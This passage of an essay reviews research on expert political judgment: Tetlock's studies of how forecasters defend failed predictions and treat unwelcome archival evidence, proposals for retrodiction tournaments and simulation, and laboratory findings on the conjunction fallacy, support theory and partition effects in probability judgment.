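Tetlock describes several defences besides the close call. An expert could say that an outside shock had made a sound forecast fail. Someone who expected the Soviet system to survive despite its problems might have assumed that no general secretary would dismantle it, and might regard Gorbachev as an accident that no one could have predicted from a theory of the system. An expert who had made a conditional forecast could also say that the condition never held. For instance, a forecast that rapid market reform would revive an economy is not refuted if the government never really tried such reform.

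Experts could also claim that they were wrong only about the timing. For example, those who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada by 1997 could say that it would still leave, but later. This defense is the forecaster's version of the second-order counterfactual, and no evidence can count against it unless the expert names a new date.

Experts also replied that politics is too unpredictable for any single failed forecast to mean much. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the 2005 book, that forecasters who thought they were good at the start sounded like radical skeptics about forecasting by the end. Some experts admitted the error but said it was the right one to make, because overestimating the Soviet Union was safer than underestimating it.

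Any of these defenses can be true, but experts who had been right seldom used them, even though the same facts applied to everyone. If politics is too unpredictable for a failed forecast to count against a theory, a successful one shouldn't count for much in its favor either.

Collins writes that many experts claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, and that foxes were less prone to this than hedgehogs. Experts who misremember their forecasts this way see no failure to defend. One hedgehog suggested that hindsight bias might be useful because it unclutters the mind.

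### How much a failure should cost

When the specialists were at least 80 percent confident in a forecast, they were right at most 40 percent of the time. Well-calibrated forecasters would have been right at least 80 percent of the time.

This result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. Dozens of experts took part, but they were forecasting the fates of only three countries, and one surprise in Moscow made many of them wrong at once. If every specialist had correctly given the Communist Party an 80 percent chance of survival, all of them would still have been wrong one time in five. The experts' disagreement makes the result more convincing. If half of a group is 80 percent sure that a regime will last and the other half is 80 percent sure that it won't, only half can be right, so the group as a whole is overconfident whatever happens.

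Tetlock also asked the specialists afterwards how confident they were in their understanding of the situation. On a nine-point scale, those who had been right averaged 6.8 and those who had been wrong averaged 6.5, a difference of about 4 percent of the scale's range.

An example with made-up numbers shows how large the difference might have been. A specialist is 70 percent sure of a view on which Soviet hardliners are strong. The party has an 80 percent chance of surviving if this view is right and a 30 percent chance if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the specialist's confidence after the party falls should be

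(0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.40.

If the party had survived, the same rule would have raised confidence to about 0.86. Vindicated and refuted specialists should therefore differ in confidence by 46 percentage points, but Tetlock found almost no difference.

A near miss can justify part of the specialist's claim. Suppose that when the party falls, it is twice as likely to fall narrowly if hardliners are strong as it is if they are weak. Learning that the coup came close then raises confidence from 0.40 to about 0.57, still below the original 0.70. To cancel the failure completely, a narrow fall would have to be three and a half times as likely, rather than twice. The specialist had also already allowed for bad luck by giving the party a 20 percent chance of falling even if hardliners were strong.

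One objection is that forecasts are poor tests of theories, because theories of international relations predict what happens if other things are equal, and in world politics they never are. Tetlock has come to accept much of this objection. In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), he argues that a theorist's forecasting accuracy is weak evidence of whether the theory is true. He still thinks it reasonable to examine the track records of theorists who take part in high-stakes policy debates.

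If that is right, the scores of 6.8 and 6.5 reflect less badly on the experts, since neither group had learned much about its theory. But the concession makes their original 80 percent confidence harder to defend. A failed forecast leaves a theory untouched only if the outcome was about equally likely whether the theory was true or false, and in that case the theory gave the expert no special reason to be confident. Specialists who based their confidence on a theory in 1988 can't then say in 1993 that the result had no bearing on it.

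### The same close call in two roles

Tetlock's 1998 paper, subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right", found that experts with a strong theory tended to reject the claim that Hitler almost won, which threatened their explanation of the past. Experts whose forecasts had failed tended to accept the claim that the Communist Party almost survived. On average, experts with a high need for closure showed both tendencies more strongly. The 2002 chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* likewise links a preference for simple, final explanations to greater overconfidence and a stronger tendency to cling to beliefs.

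This reversal suggests that it mattered to experts whether a close call was welcome. The correlational studies had left open the possibility that some experts reject close calls simply because they think history has little room to go differently. Such experts should also reject the close calls that excuse their own forecasts. They should say, for example, that the Soviet Union fell for deep reasons and that a few sober plotters would have made no difference. People with a high need for closure did the opposite.

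This argument has a gap because the two studies asked about different events. Someone can consistently believe that Germany was bound to lose in the 1940s and that the Soviet Union might have survived 1991, since Germany's enemies had far larger economies, while the coup depended on a handful of people over three days. A better test would use one event that could both support and threaten an expert's position. A specialist who had predicted that the party would survive would welcome the idea that the coup almost succeeded. If that specialist were teaching students ten years later that a decaying economy doomed the Soviet Union, the same idea would be unwelcome. If the specialist's estimate of the coup's chances had fallen over those ten years without any new evidence about the coup, the same person would have reversed their judgment of the same event.

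### Documents that experts did not expect

So far, events had determined which experts were wrong, and Tetlock could only record how they reacted. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Possible Pasts and Probable Futures* (1999), an article he later reworked into the 2002 chapter, he could choose which experts were wrong.

The article's first two studies were again correlational, but they dealt with political ideology instead of theories of world politics. Experts on the right and the left disagreed about how alternative histories would have turned out. For example, conservatives tended to doubt that Soviet communism would have become much milder if the party had removed Stalin in the late 1920s. They were also more inclined than liberals to think the Cold War would have lasted longer without Ronald Reagan's tough line in the 1980s. Such disagreements are familiar from public debate and, like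 the earlier correlations, don't show what causes what.

In Studies 3 to 5, experts read about a hypothetical discovery in the archives that bore on a disputed counterfactual. Tetlock randomly varied what the documents showed, so some experts read a version that supported their side and others read one that undermined it. The experts then judged how credible the discovery was.

Suppose researchers have found minutes of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner committee, from the early 1980s. In one version, the minutes show Soviet leaders deciding that they can't afford to match Reagan's military build-up and must seek an agreement. In the other, they show the build-up strengthening the hardliners and delaying reform. The archive and the researchers are the same in both versions. Conservatives should like the first version and liberals the second.

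Experts were more critical of a discovery when it contradicted their beliefs. They were more likely to doubt that the documents were authentic or representative of the rest of the archive, and to question the competence and motives of the researchers who found them. They overlooked the same possible faults when the documents supported their beliefs. Tetlock concluded that such defences slow learning from history and keep people from changing theoretical camps.

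One can write the comparison as an equation of the kind used for the studies of covering laws:

criticism = *a* + *b*₁ × version + *b*₂ × ideology + *b*₃ × (version × ideology).

The coefficient *b*₃ measures the double standard, which is how much the change in criticism from one version to the other depends on the reader's politics. If conservatives distrusted all archival research, that would show up in *b*₂, and if everybody found one version less believable, that would show up in *b*₁.

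The archive experiment provides the strongest causal evidence in these studies that ideology affects how experts treat evidence. Readers were randomly assigned to one of two versions, so the two groups were alike on average in knowledge, temperament and experience of archives. If criticism rose when the conclusion changed, the conclusion caused the rise. We can't draw the same inference from the forecasts, because the specialists who were wrong about the Soviet Union differed from those who were right in ways that led them to different forecasts.

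The experiments show that an unwelcome conclusion makes experts more critical, and that politics predicts which conclusions are unwelcome. But because Tetlock could not assign people their politics, the experiments can't show whether the underlying cause is a conservative's general outlook or a specific opinion about Reagan that most conservatives happen to share. A hypothetical document is also easy to dismiss. If the discovery were real, experts could read the minutes themselves and might have to defend their doubts to colleagues, which could make them fairer or more stubborn.

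### When it is reasonable to doubt a document

In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had Hitler's diaries. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper at first vouched for them. Within two weeks, tests by the West German Federal Archives found materials in the paper and bindings that manufacturers had only begun to use after the war. Some historians had been suspicious because they didn't recognise the Hitler in the diaries, and they were right to rely on what they already knew about him.

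People misread genuine documents too. Darnton (2018), in *Archives and Inference*, quotes a warning from a well-known guide to case studies that the chance of misreading the significance of archival documents is "enormous". A Politburo member who told his colleagues that American pressure left them no choice may have believed it, or he may have used it to argue for cuts he already wanted, and the minutes would look the same in both cases.

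So some difference between conservatives and liberals is legitimate, and a calculation shows how much. Suppose that a document says Reagan's build-up forced Soviet concessions. If this is true, the chance of finding such a document is 0.8. If it is false, there is still a chance of 0.1, because documents can be forged or misread. A conservative who was already 90 percent sure should now be about 99 percent sure. A liberal who gave the claim a 10 percent chance should move to

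(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.47.

The liberal therefore still thinks the document is slightly more likely than not to be misleading, while the conservative puts the chance at about 1 percent. Both reasoned correctly from their initial beliefs, but they would seem very biased to someone who saw only their ratings of the document.

But the liberal in this example has moved a long way, from 0.10 to 0.47. A second document of the same quality, from an independent source, should raise the figure to about 0.88. Doubting a surprising document is reasonable if the doubter still gives it some weight and changes sides when enough such documents accumulate. Doubt becomes a way to defend the belief when the doubter finds a fresh objection to each new document and never revises the belief.

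A surprising conclusion is a reason to suspect an error somewhere, just as a thermometer reading of 60 degrees in London is a reason to suspect the thermometer, but it is a poor reason to think that particular researchers are dishonest or skipped a check their report describes. Experts who lower their opinion of a method because they dislike its result are making a mistake similar to letting the theory of deterrence affect their view of the weather over Cuba. Suspicions about the Hitler diaries led to a better procedure, a test of the paper that did not depend on anyone's opinion of Hitler.

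### Predicting what the files will say

Experts would find it harder to apply a double standard if they had to say in advance what a document should show, as they would in a retrodiction tournament. Gill and colleagues also suggest simpler ways to make and test retrodictions. Historians could add a paragraph of predictions to an article, as the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did in a 2000 article on why the Soviet Union retreated at the end of the Cold War. They could publish what they expect to find before they go to the archive. Or they could look through old books for guesses they can now check against new evidence, although authors who were vague at the time could easily explain away a miss.

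Tournaments need more organisation, but they can put the same questions to many people. The organisers already know the answers, so nobody has to wait for an archive to open. They can ask multiple-choice or open-ended questions and record each participant's reasoning. Forecasting tournaments in the 1980s and 1990s produced nearly 30,000 forecasts in this way, which are far more informative than the outcomes in three countries.

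Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which would suit retrodictions as well. For a yes-or-no question it is

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose that two historians predict that a set of cabinet minutes will show a minister threatening to resign, one with 90 percent confidence and the other with 60 percent. If the minutes show no threat, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.36. If they do show one, the scores are 0.01 and 0.16. Confidence pays when it is justified and costs a great deal when it isn't. The score takes no account of how close the minister came to resigning.

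Retrodiction also removes some of the excuses available to forecasters. Scholars cannot blame an outside shock that came after the prediction, because the events were already over. They also have less room to claim that the prediction was merely early, since the minutes of a 1983 meeting will not change. They can still claim that the document is a forgery or that others have misread it. To deal with this, Gill and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration, in which scholars with rival interpretations agree beforehand on which predictions matter and how to test them. A historian who has accepted the Politburo minutes as a fair test can hardly reject them after reading them on the grounds that the secretary was unreliable.

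Some historians will say that they already correct themselves when new evidence appears. Veronica Wedgwood, for example, rewrote her 1935 biography of the Earl of Strafford, a minister of Charles I, and published the new version in 1961. Gill and colleagues reply that such revisions are rare and that authors seldom explain what misled them. They answer the objection that history is too irregular to predict by saying that nobody has checked whether it is. They don't expect high scores. In one set of studies, social scientists who forecast trends such as depression and political polarisation during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic did no better than ordinary Americans.

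Gill and colleagues' advice on improving forecasts may help here as well. They suggest that historians make a prediction, ask why it might be wrong, and then make a second one from different assumptions. The average of many people's independent guesses also tends to be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. It is still unknown whether either method works for judgments about the past.

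The choice of documents is a more serious difficulty. War has destroyed some records, and some leaders wrote little down. Governments also decide what to release. Britain's National Archives opens many files after twenty years, but officials can hold back sensitive ones for longer, and those may be the files that show events taking an unexpected turn. Tournament organisers could make this worse by choosing documents that surprised them, since surprising documents make good questions. Experts with conventional views would then look worse than they are. Drawing documents at random from each new release would prevent organisers from favouring surprising ones, but it would not make up for records that are missing or withheld.

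Tournaments can only test claims about what happened, but some of those facts help show how close another outcome came to happening. Archives might show how many Soviet officers refused orders in August 1991, what the plotters planned to do with Yeltsin, and whether they had agreed on an economic policy. If the files showed that most commanders had already decided to disobey, the coup was not as close to succeeding as it looked. The files could not show what the Soviet Union would have been like in 1993 if the coup had succeeded.

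### Replaying history on a computer

In a 2010 symposium on *Expert Political Judgment*, the political scientist Ian Lustick proposed using computer simulation to study worlds that never existed. He argued that Tetlock had begun in the 1990s by hoping to make counterfactual reasoning more rigorous, but had then become pessimistic about the experts who would have to do it. Lustick agreed that people learn poorly from history, both because it runs only once and because they are biased, but he thought simulation could reduce both problems. Tetlock had considered simulation and judged it promising in theory but impractical and unlikely to persuade people. Lustick thought Tetlock was wrong to give up on it.

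Much of this work uses agent-based models. The programmer creates many simulated people or groups, gives each one rules for responding to the others, and lets them interact. Some events in the model are random, so the same starting conditions can lead to different results. If the programmer runs the model 1,000 times and the government falls in 300 runs, its chance of falling in that model is about 30 percent. To study a counterfactual, the programmer changes one starting condition, such as the leader's health, and runs the model another 1,000 times.

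Tetlock replied to his critics in the same issue, but he answered them more clearly in later work. In *The simulation manifesto*, Lustick and Tetlock (2021) describe how American intelligence analysts traditionally studied particular countries in depth, and how after the attacks of 11 September 2001 they also needed statistics about many kinds of threat. They argue that neither approach can anticipate rare events with large effects, such as sneak attacks and pandemics. For these, they want simulation models that allow "replays of history" from a mixture of starting conditions, chance and theories of cause and effect.

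Their worked example concerns an election in Bangladesh. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Replication Materials for "The simulation manifesto"*, an agent-based model of the country's politics helped the American government plan its policy there in summer 2013. It was one of many such projects over some twenty-five years, so simulation is clearly practical enough for governments to use, though this doesn't show that the answers were right.

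A simulation would make it harder to treat close calls as the experts did. In any one model, the probability that the Communist Party survives and the probability that it falls add up to 1. A modeller who excuses a failed forecast by saying that the coup almost succeeded has to keep the same probabilities when explaining why the Soviet Union collapsed. Anyone else can change an assumption and see how much the result depends on it. *Reaction* (2021), a commentary on the joint paper, welcomes the proposal because geopolitical analysis is often prone to groupthink and its problems are too complex for people to simulate in their heads.

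They add that a simulation must rest on suitable theories and well-motivated assumptions, which experts still disagree about. Someone who believes in balancing will build it into the model, and Hitler will lose in most runs. Running the model a million times makes the figure a more precise description of the model, but not of what would have happened. With 300 falls in 1,000 runs, the statistical error is about 1.5 percentage points, while the error from having the wrong theory could be 50 points.

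Modellers could partly test their simulations by retrodiction. Before an archive opens, they could predict facts they don't know, such as how many regional party secretaries supported the 1991 coup, and then compare the predictions with the files. They would have to do this for many facts, since one success could be luck. Even then, two models might fit every document equally well but give different answers about what the plotters would have done if they had won.

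## Why more detail can raise judged probability: the laboratory evidence

An outcome in a computer model has the same probability however it is described, but people's probability judgments change with the description. Psychologists have found that professionals as well as students can give a higher probability to a story when it includes more detail, and to a class of outcomes when it is divided into specific cases. Added detail should never make a story more probable, and dividing a class should leave its total probability unchanged.

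### The earthquake and the flood

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known experiments on elaboration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia how likely various events were in 1983. Half the students judged a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. California is in North America, so the flood alone must be at least as likely as the earthquake and flood together. But the students' average estimate was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

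Professional forecasters made the same mistake by a wider margin. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Their average estimate was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. Poland was under martial law at the time, so an invasion was easy to imagine.

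A question about oil produced a smaller gap. The forecasters put the probability of a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, and the probability of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning the prices added less.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so no single forecaster was inconsistent. Tversky and Kahneman call such a difference between groups a "conjunction error". They reserve "conjunction fallacy" for people who see both descriptions and still judge the combination more probable than one of its parts.

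People can judge a description more probable when it includes more detail. In the most famous case, Tversky and Kahneman had 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. 85 percent judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller". When Linda was described only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the combination as less probable than either of its parts.

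Knowing the subject did not prevent the fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman gave practicing physicians a problem about a woman with a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is a typical symptom of such a clot, and partial paralysis is a very untypical one. Physicians tended to rank the two symptoms together as more probable than paralysis alone. Across five such problems, an average of 91 percent of physicians committed the fallacy. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another group of 24 physicians the same mistake in their own answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended it.

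### Why adding a cause helps

Tversky and Kahneman use the causal link between an earthquake and a flood to explain why people judge the two together more probable than the flood alone. Linda resembles a feminist, but the earthquake does not make the flood more typical of anything. It is also easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if Soviet troops entered Poland than to judge how likely both events are. Suppose a forecaster gives the invasion a 2 percent chance, and a break in relations a 25 percent chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is then 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or half a percent. But a forecaster who starts from 25 percent and adjusts downward because an invasion is unlikely may not adjust far enough.

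In one experiment, students read that researchers had picked a Mr. F. at random for a health survey, and 58 percent thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr. G., only 29 percent thought the combination more probable. Both versions combine the same two facts, but age helps to explain the heart attack only in the first.

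Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might find by how likely it was. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 percent did, although the added motive rules out killings for revenge or in self-defense. In their experiment, a motive raises the judgment most if it is plausible but does not come to mind unprompted. Much of the work of historians and political analysts is finding such causes, so their scenarios may be especially prone to the effect.

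Added detail can also make a description seem less probable. Students judged "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either part alone. Tversky and Kahneman chose their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results do not show how common such errors are in general.

### Is it only a misunderstanding?

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people who saw both statements about Linda took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. With the wording changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent still rated the combination higher. Such a misunderstanding also can't explain the forecasters' answers because, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the group that judged a suspension of relations never saw the version with Poland and so had no reason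 to read the question as "suspension but no invasion".

People may also prefer an informative answer to a safe one. A forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 percent is more useful than a forecast of 3 to 12 percent, though less likely to come true. This preference makes sense in conversation, but a bet pays nothing extra for an informative answer. Even so, when Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent chose the combination.

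Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages has a much larger effect. Students were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave the combination the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 percent made this error. The rate fell to 11 percent among students who first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

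Tversky and Kahneman think that counting individuals makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. Other psychologists emphasize the ambiguity of the word "probability", which in everyday use can mean something like "plausibility", whereas "how many" has one meaning. In 2001 Kahneman and a critic, Ralph Hertwig, tested their rival predictions together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Counting did not remove the effect in every version of the question, so the wording explains only some of the errors.

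This remedy is harder to apply to politics. A forecaster can imagine 100 crises like the one over Poland and estimate how many would lead to a Soviet invasion, but must first decide which crises count as similar.

The opposite mistake is to multiply the probabilities of the steps in one detailed story and treat the tiny product as the probability of the outcome. If a diplomatic break by way of Poland has a half-percent chance, a diplomatic break by any route has at least that chance, because it could also follow from a spy scandal or a clash at sea. Tversky and Kahneman note that, for a similar reason, people who judge by scenarios tend to overrate the chance that plans will succeed and underrate the chance that they will fail. A plan with ten steps, each 90 percent likely to work, succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. People easily overlook the possible failures because each one is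 unlikely.

### Support theory

To judge how likely a plan is to fail, one could list the ways in which it might fail and judge each of them. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why such a list tends to raise the total in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses, and not to the events themselves. Each hypothesis has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability that hypothesis A is true rather than hypothesis B is

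P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each.

The theory's other main assumption concerns descriptions of different detail. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate it with homicide, which consists of homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger:

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(by an acquaintance) + s(by a stranger).

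The left inequality means that naming the two kinds can add support. The right one, from work by Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky, means that judging the kinds separately can add still more. This pattern is called subadditivity: a whole receives less support than the sum of its separately judged parts.

An example with invented numbers shows how the theory works. An analyst of a border crisis between two countries gives peace a probability of 0.70 and violence 0.30. A colleague then asks about six non-overlapping kinds of violence, distinguished by how the fighting starts, such as a skirmish between patrols or an air strike. The analyst considers each in turn and gives it 0.10. These probabilities and the 0.70 for peace add up to 1.30.

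Support theory can reproduce all of these answers. Suppose peace has a support of 7 and "violence" a support of 3, which gives them probabilities of 7/10 and 3/10. Suppose also that each of the six kinds of violence has a support of 1 when it is named. An analyst judging the probability of an air strike compares it with everything else. Peace contributes 7 to the support for everything else, and the other five kinds of violence contribute only 2 in total because they are not named. The air strike therefore gets a probability of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, and so does each of the other kinds when it is the one named.

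The result also depends on whether the probabilities must sum to 1. If the colleague lists peace alongside the six kinds of violence and scales their probabilities to total 1, peace gets 7/13, or about 0.54, and violence gets 6/13, or about 0.46. So the same analyst, with the same knowledge, can give violence a probability of 0.30, 0.46 or 0.60.

The theory predicts that judgments of only two possibilities add up to 1, because they have the same denominator. An expert who judges "war" and "no war" without thinking of specific kinds of either should therefore be consistent. The judgments should add up to more than 1 only when there are three or more possibilities.

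### What physicians left out

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested these predictions on doctors and medical students. They gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the woman had only one condition, so their answers had to add up to 100 percent.

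The long list named three diagnoses that the short list included under "none of the above." Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50 percent, while those with the long list gave the three diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. Doctors with the short list gave gastroenteritis 31 percent and those with the long list gave it 16 percent, although both had the same information about the patient.

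In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Each judged only one of four outcomes, and the average answers were:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

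Redelmeier and colleagues attribute this total to attention, with each physician concentrating on the outcome in the question and giving too little weight to the others. Forgetting can't explain it, since doctors don't need to be reminded that a patient might live for five years. The researchers think memory also affected the judgments about diagnoses, where the longer list could remind doctors of conditions they had missed.

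Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people simply exaggerate the chance of whatever outcome they are asked about. They gave the heart attack case to 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99. If people always exaggerated the outcome in the question, this total should also have been well above 100.

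Some participants may also have given higher estimates because they inferred that a doctor would ask about an outcome only if it was fairly likely. But the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, and the inference should have raised the students' total as well.

Naming possibilities also changed what medical students said they would do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to another 148 students. Twenty percent recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32 percent when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

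Support theory also allows the evidence for every possibility to grow at once. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people at Stanford to judge the probability that a student was majoring in each of four social sciences, given one course the student had taken. Only 7 gave probabilities that added up to 1 or less. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which fit most social sciences, than when it was French literature or physics. Clues in a detective story can likewise make each suspect look guiltier in turn, even though only one of them did it. Rich evidence may therefore make people's answers less consistent.

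### A car that will not start

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had already shown in 1978 how much people miss when a list leaves things out. Their experiment, which they describe again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), used fault trees, diagrams that engineers draw to organize the ways a system can fail. One group saw a tree with six main reasons why a car might not start, such as a weak battery, plus a branch for all other problems. Another group saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Everyone estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

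Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average did the same task. These are the average shares, in percent:

| Cause | Ordinary people, full tree (93) | Ordinary people, pruned tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, pruned tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
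| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0 | not shown | 38.1 | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |

For people who saw the pruned tree, "all other problems" included the three missing branches. To agree with those who saw the full tree, ordinary people in the pruned-tree group should have given that category 46.8 percent, but they gave it 14.0 percent. Mechanics should have given it 44.1 percent but gave it 21.5 percent.

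The ordinary people answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist. Deleting the three branches and scaling the remaining four up proportionally to total 100 percent gives the battery 43 percent, fuel 32, the engine 12 and other problems 13, all within about a point of their actual answers.

The mechanics seem to have adjusted for the missing branches more than Slovic and colleagues imply when they describe them as almost as insensitive as ordinary people. If the mechanics had ignored those branches, they would have assigned about 10 percent to other problems. They assigned 21.5 percent, about a third of the way from 10 percent to the consistent answer, while ordinary people hardly adjusted at all. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups had just 13 and 16 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laypeople, similarly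 found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree but still did not adjust fully.

### Equal shares

Many of these results have another explanation, which doesn't require anything new to come to mind. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, such as one half each for two possibilities or one seventh each for seven, and then adjust too little for what they know. A class therefore gets more probability when it is split into more of the listed possibilities.

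*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a model that combines equal shares with support. In a simple version, a judgment might be 80 percent the analyst's own view and 20 percent equal shares. Suppose that the analyst of the border crisis really thinks violence has a probability of 0.25. If the only choices are peace and violence, the answer will be

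0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 1/2 = 0.30.

If violence takes up six of seven places on the list, it will be

0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 6/7 = 0.37.

Violence gains 7 percentage points just because it has more places.

The medical results are consistent with both support theory and equal shares. Equal shares would give the unnamed diagnoses one third on the short list and two thirds on the long one, and the doctors' answers were also higher for the long list, at 69 percent compared with 50. For the heart attack patient, equal shares implies that a physician judging one outcome against "anything else" starts from one half, which pulls the total of four such judgments towards 200 percent and the total of two towards 100. This explanation fits the observed totals of 164 and 99 percent as well as support theory does. Equal shares could also explain why the mechanics gave more to other problems, since the pruned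 tree had four branches and three of their four answers were closer to 25 percent than simple neglect would predict.

A better test would divide a class such as violence into kinds that nobody could have forgotten, such as fighting that begins on a Monday, fighting that begins on a Tuesday, and so on. These categories wouldn't remind the analyst of anything, so if the total probability still rose, the cause would have to be either the number of categories or the attention paid to each one.

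Fox and Rottenstreich found in 2003 that the wording of a question can change the number of possibilities people divide probability among. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. The two questions have the same answer, but people gave higher probabilities when the wording suggested two possibilities. In one study, 49 percent of those who saw the many-possibilities wording answered with an exactly equal share, such as one seventh, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the other wording.

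Those studies had at most 144 participants each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans. Their study was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data, which makes a disappointing result less likely to go unpublished. They consider the replication mostly successful, though the effects were weaker than in the original. The findings replicated for most of the probability questions, including one about a job applicant on whom participants had some information. One probability question gave no consistent support, and neither did a study of bets, in which the original had found that 23 percent took a risky option under one wording and 11 percent under the other. Equal shares therefore influence the probabilities people report, but the evidence that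 they affect choices is weak.

### When unpacking lowers a judgment

In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that naming members of a class can lower the judged probability of the class, although support theory predicts that it will rise or stay the same. People gave a lower probability to a person dying of pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease than to a person dying of disease, though both descriptions cover the same deaths. Naming common causes such as heart disease and cancer did not lower the judged probability.

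The likely reason is that "disease" already makes people think of heart disease and cancer. Listing less typical examples draws attention away from these, and "any other disease" doesn't bring it back. Support theory would have to drop the left-hand inequality in the homicide example to allow for this.

Averaging could produce the same pattern. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone. Real probabilities can't work this way, but people would make this error if they averaged the probabilities of a likely event and an unlikely one. Averaging can't fully explain the effects of detail, however. An average always lies between the numbers that go into it, but in one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems about a runner, 48 percent of students ranked a combination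 of two results above *both* of its parts.

Even the prediction that the judged probabilities of two complementary claims add up to 1 has exceptions. In a study Laura Macchi and colleagues reported in 1999, one group judged the probability that gasoline freezes at a lower temperature than alcohol, and another group judged the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline. The two groups' averages added up to less than 1. Most people know little about either liquid's freezing point, so both claims may seem poorly supported.

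When someone unpacks a class of historical outcomes, the kinds they choose therefore matter as well as the number. Dividing violence in a border crisis into invasions and air strikes may raise its judged probability, while listing unlikely causes, as in "a feud between customs officers, a stray balloon, or any other cause of violence", may lower it. Judging each kind separately and adding the results is less prone to this problem, because an unlikely kind can add only a little to the sum but can't reduce it.

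### Which answer is nearer the truth?

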